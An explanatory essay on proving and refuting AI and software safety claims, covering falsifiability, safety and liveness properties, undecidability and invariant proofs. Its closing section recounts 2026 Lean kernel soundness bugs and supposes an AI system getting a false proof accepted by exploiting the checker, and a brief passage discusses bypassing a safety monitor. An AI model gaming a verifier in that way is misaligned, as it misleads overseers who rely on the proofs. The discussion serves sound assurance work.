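# Universal and Probabilistic Safety Claims: What Can Be Proved, What Can Be Refuted, and Under Which Assumptions

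## What a safety claim says

A safety claim is a statement about the harm that a system can cause. Engineers make such claims about autopilots, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems, and AI developers now make them about their models, usually because someone must decide whether to allow the system into use. Most safety claims take one of two forms. A universal safety claim is that no harm occurs in any state or run within a stated range. A probabilistic claim is that failures occur with at most a stated probability or rate. People confuse the two partly because both can concern the same machine and the same kind of accident, and both tend to be shortened to "it's safe" in ordinary speech.

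Suppose a warehouse robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, detects stationary obstacles at a distance of 2 metres, reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more. Its manufacturer might make the universal claim that the robot never hits an obstacle in any foreseen state, or the probabilistic claim that it hits one at most once in a million hours. An engineer can support the universal claim by calculating the stopping distance, while the probabilistic claim usually needs extensive driving records.

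### The parts of a claim

Anyone making a safety claim needs to specify the system, the harm, the range of states, the quantifier and the assumptions. Otherwise, the reader has to guess them.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a system as anything that interacts, across a boundary, with other things, which form its environment. The manufacturer can draw the robot's boundary around the chassis, or can include the software that assigns routes and the staff who mop the floor. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes drawing the boundary too narrowly as a known cause of failure. It also argues that it makes no sense to discuss safety apart from an environment, because the hazards are in the environment. For this reason, the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers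 but never software on its own. Likewise, the robot's braking code can be called safe or unsafe only for a robot with particular brakes in a particular warehouse.

A claim covers only the harm it names. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, give "System *S* is free of hazard *H*" as a typical form of claim. Their example is also a warehouse robot, and its hazards include falling down the stairs and dumping valuables as well as collisions. Both of the manufacturer's claims concern only collisions, so a robot that satisfied them could still drive off a loading dock.

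A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the robot's position and speed, the positions of obstacles, and how well the tyres grip. Nobody can list every state of a real warehouse, so engineers reason over a system model, a description of the system and its surroundings that keeps only some features. A state is foreseen if the model represents it and unforeseen otherwise. If the model contains only stationary obstacles, a state with a moving forklift is unforeseen, even if the designers know that forklifts cross the aisles. Some industries have their own names for the foreseen range. Nuclear engineers speak of a "design basis", the worst environmental challenges that the system has to cope with, and makers of self-driving cars specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which they intend the car to drive.

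The quantifier sets how much of the range the claim covers: all of it, some of it, or a proportion. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves collision avoidance for a broad class of robot controllers, using a logic that has one symbol for "in every run" and another for "in at least one run". The work needed both symbols, because "in every run the robot stays clear of the shelves" is a safety claim, while "in at least one run the robot reaches the loading bay" is a modest claim that the robot can do its job. A safety claim that held only "in at least one run" would be worthless, since nearly any robot manages one run without a crash. A proportion, such as 999 runs in 1,000, makes the claim probabilistic, and whoever makes it must then specify which runs count and how often each kind occurs.

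An assumption is a condition that a safety claim relies on but does not establish. The universal claim about the robot relies on assumptions about the sensor's range, the reaction time and the strength of the brakes. Changing the assumptions usually changes which harm can be ruled out. When Mitsch and colleagues assumed that obstacles never move, they could prove that the robot never touches one. When they let obstacles move at up to a known top speed, they could prove only that the robot does not collide while it is itself moving, because no controller can stop a cart from running into a parked robot. To prove that the robot also leaves other vehicles enough room to stop, they had to assume how hard those vehicles brake and how quickly they react. Any of these results could be described as provable collision avoidance.

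An engineer can write "the floor is dry" as an assumption or leave wet floors out of the model. The claim covers the same warehouse conditions either way, but a written assumption is easier to check at the site because the reader doesn't first have to notice that the model omits wet floors.

### The two standard forms

Put together, these parts give the universal form:

> If assumptions *A* hold, then for every state *s* in model *M*, no harm occurs in *s*.

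In symbols, with *H(s)* for "harm occurs in *s*":

$$A \Rightarrow \forall s \in M:\ \neg H(s)$$

For the robot, *H* is contact with an obstacle, and *A* contains the conditions on sensor, reaction time and brakes. *M* contains every position and speed that the robot can reach from a standstill clear of obstacles, for every arrangement of stationary obstacles. The robot has to start from a standstill because no controller could stop it in time if it started at full speed ten centimetres from a wall. Mitsch and colleagues also began their proof of static safety from a stopped robot.

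The probabilistic form is:

> The probability of harm per demand is at most *p* under operational profile *Q*.

$$P_Q(\text{harm on a demand}) \le p$$

A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, here an obstacle in the robot's path. The operational profile is the set of probabilities with which different inputs and situations arise in real use. The manufacturer stated the robot's collision rate per hour, so it has to be converted to a rate per demand. If the robot meets 20 obstacles an hour, one collision in a million hours is one in 20 million demands, and *p* is 5 × 10⁻⁸. If a robot that only just meets this figure is moved to a warehouse with 200 obstacles an hour, each no harder to avoid than before, it will hit one about every 100,000 hours. That is ten times the claimed hourly rate, although the robot has not changed.

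Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a product's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. The appropriate unit also depends on the system. A rate per hour suits a system that actively controls a dangerous process, while a probability of failure on demand suits an emergency shutdown system, which sits idle until something goes wrong in the reactor. For flight controls, a rate per flight may be better than a rate per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

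Even a very small *p* allows accidents. Littlewood and Strigini consider the often-quoted aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and calculate a chance of about one in ten that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has at least one such failure over 30 years. The rate allowed for the robot is a thousand times higher. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, operates for two million hours annually, so an average of two collisions a year is within the manufacturer's claim.

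Probabilistic claims about software can seem odd because an input that makes a program fail once will make it fail every time until somebody removes the fault. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, reply that the uncertainty is about the inputs, since nobody can predict all future inputs or knows which of them would trigger a fault. This seems to answer the worry about determinism, but the assessor still has to know *Q*, which can be difficult for a new product in a new setting. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to predicting software failures with the statistics of random hardware failures. Standards bodies are split. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts such techniques, while DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, rejects them.

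Neither of the two claims about the robot implies the other. Suppose the robot never hits anything in a foreseen state, but forklifts cross the aisles, which was not foreseen, and it hits one every 10,000 hours. Then the universal claim is true and the probabilistic claim is false. The reverse is true if, once in ten million hours, a software fault makes the robot set off again too early and nudge the pallet it had stopped for.

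If real use never left the model and the assumptions always held, the universal claim would be stronger than the probabilistic one. Gleirscher and Kugele illustrate this with the requirement that the *mean* number of steps before the first bad event be greater than *n*. Replacing "mean" with "minimum" and letting *n* go to infinity turns this into the requirement that the bad event never happens.

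### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required for a stated time or number of demands. Safety concerns harm, whether or not the system performs as required, so a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable.

A robot that never leaves its charger is safe but useless. It also satisfies the safety theorems that Mitsch and colleagues proved, because their models always allow the controller to brake and, once stopped, to stay where it is. They therefore proved separately that a safe robot can still reach a waypoint and get through an intersection. Computer scientists call such properties, which require that something good eventually happens, liveness properties. Safety and liveness can conflict, because a robot must move to make progress but often must stop to stay safe.

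A reliable system can still be unsafe. The engineering society IEEE notes in its overview of safety that this is true of a system whose normal operation exposes workers to toxins or hazardous energy. Gleirscher and Kugele observe that a mobile robot with no failed component can kill someone if it lacks a function to stop early for moving obstacles. Making a system more reliable can even make an accident worse. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned components, gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve may be safer for people nearby.

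Some engineers treat safety as reliability, counting only harmful failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) does this for self-driving cars, on the grounds that the statistical reasoning is the same. Showing that the probability of a fatal event is below 10⁻¹⁰ per mile takes the same reasoning as it would for a harmless breakdown, apart from practical differences such as how rare the events are and how easy they are to observe. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses "safety" and "reliability" interchangeably for the same reason when it discusses probabilities of safety-relevant failures. This works as long as "failure" means the harmful event itself, as it does in the paper by Zhao and colleagues. If "failure" means a departure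 from the specification, an assessor who counts failures will miss harm caused by a system that follows its specification, such as a robot that runs someone over.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author breaks the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the robot, the claim about collisions might rest on a calculation of stopping distance and on brake tests on the warehouse's own floor. Safety cases also contain other kinds of claims. Gleirscher and Kugele mention claims that the development process complied with a standard, and claims about how much confidence the argument itself deserves.

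The main readers of a safety case are the people who decide whether the system may operate, such as a regulator deciding whether to allow an aircraft into commercial service. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a safety case gives others a means to challenge the decision. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, envisage a wider readership of people who have a stake in the system but different kinds of knowledge. One of their examples is an AI system that predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. An engineer and a doctor would ask different questions about its safety case. Kaas and Habli trace safety cases to dissatisfaction with an older approach, in which regulators issued technical requirements that lagged behind the technology and that companies treated as a checklist. A safety case requires manufacturers and operators to show that they understand their own risks.

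The word "acceptably" implies a value judgement. Whether one collision in a million hours is good enough depends on what the robot hits, how hard, and who suffers the consequences. Kaas and Habli separate that judgement from the factual question of whether the robot meets the figure, and assign the factual question to the safety case. They call the answer fallible knowledge, meaning that a reader can have good reason to believe it even though it may turn out to be false.

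A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, if the robot hit a parked pallet while its sensor, controller and brakes all performed as assumed, the collision would contradict the universal claim about the robot. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) distinguishes requirements whose violation an observer can demonstrate by watching a system's behaviour from those whose satisfaction can be demonstrated that way. A requirement can easily belong to only one of these groups.

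## Why one failure refutes a universal claim and no number of passes proves it

Observations can refute a universal safety claim, but they cannot prove it on their own. Karl Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, traced this asymmetry to the logical form of universal statements. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans justifies it, because the next swan may be black.

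The step from the black swan to the falsity of the theory is ordinary deduction. Logicians call it modus tollens: if a theory implies a prediction and the prediction is false, the theory is false too. A collision in a single foreseen state therefore refutes the universal claim about the warehouse robot. If the robot instead avoids a collision in a thousand states, the tester knows that *H(s₁)* to *H(s₁₀₀₀)* are all false, and every one of those results would still stand if the robot crashed in state *s*₁₀₀₁. (In practice people can argue after a collision about whether the sensor or the log was at fault, but the logic is the same once they agree on what happened.)

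Popper also held that passing tests does not make a theory probable. He argued that any principle allowing that inference would need its own justification, which would require a further principle, and so on without end. In his view, a theory that has passed severe tests is "corroborated", which supports it only until a later test contradicts it. His claim about probability is much stronger than the asymmetry, and one can accept the asymmetry without it. An engineer who thinks that a million hours without a collision make the universal claim more likely can still agree that they do not entail it.

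A claim that prohibits more is easier to refute, but it also has more content, as Popper observed of laws of nature. A claim that the robot never hits a stationary or moving obstacle gives a tester more ways to refute it than a claim about stationary obstacles only, and it is worth more to the buyer because it rules out more kinds of collision.

In contrast, a single example can prove an existential statement, but failing to find one doesn't refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist", which nobody can definitively show to be false because a unicorn not found in one place might be in another. "The robot hits an obstacle in some foreseen state" is also existential, so one collision proves it but no number of clean runs refutes it. It is the negation of the universal claim that the robot hits no obstacle in any foreseen state, so proving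 one refutes the other.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out the same asymmetry in computer security. Observation can show that a system is insecure, but never that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley concludes that no observation can refute a claim that a precaution is *necessary*, because refuting "a system without X is insecure" would require identifying a secure system without X. Suppose a warehouse standard requires a rubber bumper on the grounds that robots without bumpers are unsafe. A robot that has worked for ten years without a bumper or a collision doesn't refute this, because it might hit something tomorrow. The requirement can therefore stay in the standard indefinitely even if it is mistaken, whereas one bad accident involving a robot with a bumper would refute the claim that bumpers are *enough*.

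### Testing programs

Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) applies the asymmetry to a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of factors, about 18 million billion. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds on the machine at Dijkstra's university, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users need all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones a program will need. A tester who samples pairs may miss a whole class of critical ones, such as those in which a carry runs the full length of the number.

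Dijkstra added, as a corollary, that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He argued that testing the circuit is hopeless only as long as the tester treats it as a black box, because someone who knows how it is built can reason about all the products together. In *Structured programming*, Dijkstra concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

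Programs that run several processes at once are even harder to test, because the same input can produce different runs. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, noted that the enormous number of possible execution sequences makes exhaustive testing impossible. Suppose the robot's sensor and motor processes each take 50 steps, which can interleave in any order. That gives about 10²⁹ possible orders from a single starting state. Repeating one test a million times covers at most a million of them.

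Dijkstra's remark has exceptions, and the software writer Hillel Wayne lists several in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has few enough inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. If it has infinitely many, the tester can narrow the claim, for example to every date within 10,000 years of today, and check all of those. Tests can also complete a proof if an engineer divides the inputs into classes, proves that the function is right for every member of a class if it is right for one, and then tests one member of each. In each case, the passes prove the claim only because the tester also knows, from something other than test results, that the list of inputs is complete or that the function behaves uniformly within each class.

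Wayne also defends testing on practical grounds. A failed test usually reveals a real fault, and even a little testing may find one. Proof tools tend to give false alarms, such as warning of a fault that cannot occur because the tool failed to prove that a certain list is never empty. People often ignore warnings about possible bugs, so a half-finished proof may be of little use to them. The asymmetry is therefore no reason to test less, since a manufacturer checking its robot for faults will often learn more from an afternoon of testing than from an afternoon of work on a proof.

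### Safety and liveness properties

A single failure can refute some claims about all runs but not others. To separate the two kinds, computer scientists now use the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which Lamport introduced in his 1977 paper. A safety property states that something will not happen, while a liveness property states that something eventually will, such as the robot reaching its waypoint. In Lamport's main example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. "The first process never adds a message to a full buffer" is a safety property, and "The program eventually finishes" is a liveness property.

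Lamport later recalled that these notions generalised two that Robert Floyd had used for single-process programs. Floyd had proved partial correctness, meaning that if a program stops, its answer is right, and termination, meaning that it does stop. Few multi-process programs are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed broader notions.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions of both. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A set *P* is a safety property if every run outside it has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*:

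$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here *σ* is a run, *σᵢ* is its first *i* states, and *β* is any infinite continuation. "The robot never touches a shelf" satisfies the definition. If the robot touches a shelf, it does so at an identifiable point in the run, and nothing it does afterwards can undo that. Alpern and Schneider call such a violation irremediable.

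A liveness property is one for which no finite run is irremediable. However badly things have gone so far, some continuation still satisfies the property:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

where *α* is any finite beginning. Take "the robot eventually stops". If the robot has been driving in circles for an hour, it may still stop in the next minute, and the same is true after a week. An observer who loses patience and declares the claim false has applied a deadline that the claim does not contain. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, describe the classification in just these terms: a finite observation can falsify a safety property always, and a liveness property never.

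The technical sense of "safety" differs from the everyday one. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include first-come-first-served service, even though violating it hurts no one. Conversely, "the pump eventually delivers the drug" is a liveness property, although a patient may die if it is false.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Consider "The robot reaches the loading bay, and touches nothing before it gets there." A collision on the way would refute the safety part, but no finite observation could refute the liveness part, which is that the robot eventually arrives. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. So any requirement on single runs can be split into a part that a finite observation can refute and a part that it cannot, though one of the parts may be trivial.

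Adding a deadline usually makes a liveness requirement refutable. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that while "something good will happen eventually" is a classic liveness property, "something good will happen within a certain amount of time" has many characteristics of safety. This is because time keeps moving, so the deadline eventually passes. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the robot stops within 2 seconds of detecting an obstacle. An observer who sees the robot still moving 2 seconds after detection has refuted the claim, whatever happens next.

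The deadline also makes the claim stronger, and so harder to prove. A robot that always stops within 2 seconds always stops eventually, but one that always stops eventually may take longer than 2 seconds. The stronger claim is still manageable to prove for this robot, because at 2 metres per second it needs up to 0.2 seconds to react and 1 second to brake, which leaves 0.8 seconds to spare. If a manufacturer promised only that the robot would stop eventually, a customer could never show that the promise had been broken, however long they watched.

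### What a record of passes and failures can settle

In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) use topology to give a general account of what evidence can verify or refute. They begin with the set of possible worlds that fit the background assumptions. Each piece of evidence rules out some of these worlds. A method is a rule for drawing conclusions from evidence. A verifier for a proposition is a method that never draws a false conclusion and settles on the proposition if and only if the proposition is true. A proposition is verifiable if it has a verifier and refutable if its negation has one.

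Suppose a tester runs the robot repeatedly and marks each run "pass" or "fail". A possible world is then an infinite sequence of passes and fails. After three runs, the tester has ruled out every sequence that doesn't begin with the three observed results. A proposition corresponds to the set of sequences in which it is true. The set is *open* if each sequence in it has a finite beginning that guarantees membership, whatever comes later. It is *closed* if the set of all other sequences is open. On this account, the verifiable propositions are exactly the open sets, so the refutable ones are exactly the closed sets.

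| Proposition | Can a finite record verify it? | Can a finite record refute it? | Kind of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third run fails | Yes | Yes | Open and closed |
| Some run fails | Yes | No | Open only |
| No run fails | No | Yes | Closed only |
| Only finitely many runs fail | No | No | Neither |

"No run fails" is true of only one sequence, the one in which every run passes. The set containing only that sequence is not open, because any finite string of passes also begins a sequence with a later failure. A manufacturer makes the kind of claim in the last row when it promises that a robot's early failures will end. After any record, the remaining runs could all pass or all fail, so no record can prove or refute that claim.

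Alpern and Schneider's definitions are consistent with this account. In the corresponding topology on runs, safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and liveness properties are the dense sets, which contain some continuation of every finite beginning. "Some run fails" and "only finitely many runs fail" are both dense, so no record can refute either, but a record can verify the first. Similarly, an observer can verify that the robot eventually stops by seeing it stop.

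A tester who insists on never being wrong can therefore never assert that no run will fail. Genin and Kelly also describe a more lenient standard that lets a method make mistakes as long as it settles on the proposition exactly when it is true. A tester meets this standard by saying "no run will ever fail" after every pass and withdrawing the statement at the first failure. If the robot is perfect, the tester is right from the first run onwards, but the record never proves that the statement is true.

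This applies to evidence that rules out possibilities with certainty. A random sample often rules out none of the statistical hypotheses under consideration, and Genin and Kelly develop a separate version of the theory for that case.

### Searching a program for failures

The tester with the pass-and-fail record watches the robot from outside. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) explain why there is a limit to how much better someone could do with the program's code, control over its inputs, and a very clever search for inputs that break it.

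Their title uses a classification from mathematical logic. Start with any check that a computer can finish in a limited number of steps. A Σ₁ statement has the form "there exists something that passes the check", and a Π₁ statement has the form "everything passes the check". The letters come from an older notation that wrote "there exists" as a sum and "for all" as a product. For program safety, the check is *Viol(P, x, s)*, which is true if program *P*, run on input *x* for *s* steps, has by then caused a violation. The limit on steps ensures that the check always ends. "Some input breaks *P*" is then Σ₁, and "no input breaks *P*" is Π₁:

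$$\text{Unsafe}(P):\ \exists x\,\exists s\ \mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s) \qquad\qquad \text{Safe}(P):\ \forall x\,\forall s\ \neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

A true Σ₁ statement has a witness, here an input and a number of steps, which anyone can check by running the program. No harmless input is a witness for a Π₁ statement, because it covers only one of infinitely many cases.

Kang and Kim connect this to the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program *Q* drives the robot into a wall. For any other program *e*, we can write a robot program that first runs *e* while the robot stands still, and then behaves like *Q*. This program is unsafe if *e* stops and safe if *e* runs forever. No procedure can therefore correctly sort all robot programs into safe and unsafe, because it would also solve the halting problem.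 The argument requires that at least one program is unsafe, and that running a harmless computation first neither causes a violation nor prevents the one that follows.

Kang and Kim's Proposition 1 applies this to searches that try inputs on a program one after another, up to a limit set by a stopping rule. A search reports "unsafe" if an input causes a violation and "nothing found" if it reaches the limit without one. An "unsafe" report is always correct. But they prove that any such search reports "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, provided that a computer can carry out both the search and the stopping rule.

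A search must miss infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, a table could list them all, and an amended search could look up each program in the table before reporting "nothing found". The amended search would correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe, which no procedure can do.

The proof assumes nothing about how the search picks its inputs, so it holds equally for a search that tries inputs in numerical order and for an AI model trained on every exploit ever written. A better search finds more faults within the same budget, but it still misses infinitely many unsafe programs. Without a stopping rule, a search that eventually tries every input finds a fault in every unsafe program, but it runs forever on a safe one, so someone waiting for it cannot tell a safe program from one whose fault comes later.

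Although the search misses infinitely many programs, the proposition doesn't establish how common these are among the programs that people write. They could all be contrived programs that perform some gigantic calculation before doing any harm. So a strong search that finds nothing in an ordinary braking program may still be good evidence that the program is safe. Kang and Kim are stricter, but only because of how they define "assured". They count a statement as assured only if a formal derivation of it is available, with no degrees in between, and so they call a system that has passed all its tests a "lucky guesser" about the next input. Someone who thinks that evidence comes in degrees can reject that description and still accept the theorem.

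### Two objections

Some programs can be proved safe even though safety is undecidable in general. Kang and Kim's result is that no single procedure classifies *all* programs correctly, which leaves open whether a particular program has a proof. They call it a misreading to conclude that nobody can prove a program safe. For example, if a controller's code never switches on the motors, anyone who reads the code can prove that it never drives the robot into a wall. For programs that do more, the usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the harm.

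Looking for a proof is also a search for a witness, because "*P* has a proof of safety" is a Σ₁ statement, even though the safety claim itself is Π₁. An engineer can therefore run two searches in parallel, one for an input that breaks the program and one for a proof that no input does. If either succeeds, the question is settled.

For some safe programs, neither the search for a failure nor the search for a proof ever succeeds. This is true in any fixed, consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If every safe program had a proof of its safety in such a system, one of the two searches would always end, and together they would sort all programs into safe and unsafe, which is impossible. This limit matters less in engineering than in logic, because engineers who cannot prove one version of the braking code safe can write a simpler one.

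The other objection is that real machines are finite. Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, whereas a computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. In principle someone could check every state the computer can reach, and Kang and Kim agree that, strictly speaking, undecidability does not apply to such a machine. This check would be a proof rather than a sample, because the checker would know that no state was missed.

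People can do this for small systems. A railway signal controller built from 20 two-position relays has 1,048,576 combinations, and an ordinary computer can quickly check that none of them shows green to two trains on crossing tracks. Even for Dijkstra's multiplier, a thousand circuits, each checking a billion pairs a second, could now get through all 2⁵⁴ pairs in about five hours. If each product depends only on the two factors, this would prove that the multiplier is correct. If an earlier multiplication could affect a later one, the list of pairs would not cover every case.

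The number of cases soon becomes too large to test, however. A 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ pairs of factors, which the same thousand circuits would take about 10¹⁹ years to check. A robot controller with a single kilobyte of memory has up to 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. Kang and Kim therefore treat the safety of a real system as a Π₁ statement even though its states are finite. In practice, finiteness helps only if the tester has a complete list of cases, and for a large system the tester does not.

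An engineer might try to avoid the problem by adding a monitor, such as a separate cut-off device that stops the motors whenever a laser scanner detects something too close. Then nobody has to prove anything about the main program. But the cut-off only works if every command to the motors passes through it. If the engineer can list all the wires to the motors, a person can check each one. If there are too many paths to list, as with software on a network, "every path passes through the monitor" is another universal claim, and tests that find no way around the monitor do not prove it. The engineer then needs an argument that covers the remaining paths without checking each one, as with the untested states of a large program.

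## What a proof of safety proves

A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs without checking each one, usually by relying on an invariant. The warehouse robot is simple enough that the whole argument fits on a page.

### Proving that the robot stops in time

Let *d* be the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest obstacle in its path, and let *v* be the robot's speed in metres per second. The sensor detects the obstacle when *d* falls to 2. The robot then takes up to 0.2 seconds to react, and *v* is at most 2, so it travels at most 0.4 metres before the brakes come on. At that point *d* is at least 1.6.

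The brakes now slow the robot at some rate *a*, which may vary but never drops below *b* = 2 metres per second squared. A robot that brakes at exactly *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, which is 1 metre from full speed. Subtracting this from the gap gives the robot's spare distance:

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

When braking begins, *m* is at least 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 metres. From then on the gap shrinks at rate *v*, but the distance needed to stop shrinks at least as fast:

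$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -v + \frac{va}{b} = v\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right) \ge 0$$

So *m* stays at 0.6 or more. The gap is never smaller than *m*, so it also stays at 0.6 or more. The robot stops within 1.4 metres of the point where it detected the obstacle.

That covers one stop. To cover whole runs, the engineer needs a condition for every moment, and this one will do:

- While the robot stands still, it touches nothing.
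- While it drives with nothing detected, *d* is at least 2.
- When it detected an obstacle *t* seconds ago and the brakes are not yet on, *t* is at most 0.2 and *d* is at least 2 − 2*t*.
- While it brakes, *m* is at least 0.6.

Kang and Kim divide an invariant argument into three parts. The condition must hold in every initial state, and it does here because the robot starts from a standstill, clear of obstacles. The condition must also exclude the harm, and it does because every line of the list implies that the gap is greater than zero.

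It remains to show that no step destroys the condition, which is most of the work. The calculation above covers reacting and braking, but the robot also has to set off again after a stop, and the proof fails there unless the controller waits until the next 2 metres are clear. The robot must turn only when it is standing still, since otherwise a shelf beside it could end up half a metre ahead. It should also be round, or a corner might hit something as it turns on the spot. The original description of the robot included none of these requirements. If an engineer had overlooked the rule about setting off, the proof would have failed at the same step where the resulting software fault could make the robot bump into a pallet.

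Given all three parts, the rest of the proof is by induction. If the condition is true at the start and every step preserves it, it is true after any number of steps. (The robot moves continuously, so for braking the proof uses the derivative in place of a step.) The argument doesn't depend on where the shelves are or how many obstacles the robot has already met, so it holds for every layout and for a run of any length.

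### The result is a conditional

The engineer has now proved the universal claim about the robot: if the assumptions *A* hold, no collision occurs anywhere in the model *M*. It is easy to leave out the assumptions when repeating the result.

Suppose somebody mops the floor and the brakes now manage only 1 metre per second squared. The robot needs 2 metres to stop after travelling 0.4 metres while reacting, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.9 metres per second. The theorem is still true, because it only concerned brakes that manage 2 or more. (It has some slack, as it happens. Any braking rate above 1.25 would have been enough.)

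The engineer can prove to some extent that the brakes are strong enough. A physicist can derive the braking rate from the grip of the tyres, but then the grip becomes the assumption. Eventually someone has to measure something on a particular floor on a particular day, and no number of such measurements proves the universal claim that "the brakes always manage at least 2". Nor can they prove that the real robot behaves as *M* describes. Absolute proof of safety is unavailable in the sense that *A* remains an empirical claim, even if each step from *A* to the conclusion is certain.

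In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) likewise says that a proof in computer security guarantees particular properties within a particular model and set of assumptions. Böhme quotes Herley and van Oorschot, who call it a common error to treat mathematical guarantees "as if they are properties of real-world systems".

A conditional can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other. If the engineer mistypes the assumptions so that the reaction time must be both under 0.2 seconds and over 2 seconds, no robot satisfies *A*, and any conclusion follows from *A*, including that there are no collisions. A proof checker will accept such a proof, so before relying on a proved claim, it is worth checking that at least one realistic robot meets all the assumptions.

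The proof is still useful. A sceptic who could have worried about any of infinitely many runs now has to find a false assumption, a situation outside the model or a mistake in the proof, all of which people can look for.

### Four things the proof relies on

Kang and Kim list four conditions under which a proof of safety guarantees that the deployed system is safe. The proof itself does not establish any of these conditions. The verifier that checks the proof must be sound, and the theory in which the proof is written must be consistent. The specification must mean what its author intended, and the model must fit the deployed system.

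A verifier is sound if it accepts only genuine proofs. A person can check the robot's proof, but proofs about software are usually far too long to check by hand, so engineers use proof checkers such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a relatively small program at its core, checks whether a proof is valid. A kernel's worst possible failure is accepting a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so anyone who can make the kernel accept it can also "prove" that the robot stops in time without brakes.

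This happened repeatedly in 2026. On 22 July, the Lean project fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could use the bug to get False accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the Lean project's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a different bug, in the kernel's handling of certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported it.

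Kumar's bug was more serious than Hulin's. The Lean project acknowledged that it could be exploited even through comparator, the tool the project recommends for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the bug but had one of its own, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

In September, Lean fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models. The first was in a cache and made the kernel's result for a query depend on earlier queries. The second let through an invalid proof that nanoda also accepted. The third was in the runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean runs, and could be exploited only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

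Parts of Lean other than the kernel can also mislead a user. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits got Lean to display its blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem by exploiting a low-level function that cuts up strings. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Lean's September release notes list a fix for a mismatch between the function's logical model and its runtime behavior.

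Selsam's three exploits are probably of little concern for a proof about a braking program if an honest engineer wrote it, because all three needed deliberately constructed input, which nobody would produce by accident while proving an inequality. They are more of a concern if the proof comes from a person or an AI system with a reason to get it accepted by any means. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) was too optimistic, at least for Lean in the summer of 2026, in considering it "virtually impossible" to sneak a false proof past a checker. It argued that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up when writing proofs, because the checker rejects whatever is invalid.

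Kang and Kim recommend checking the proof again with an independent verifier, proving the kernel correct, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect. A second checker helps, as nanoda did with Kumar's original exploit, but two checkers can share a mistake, or one proof can exploit a different mistake in each.

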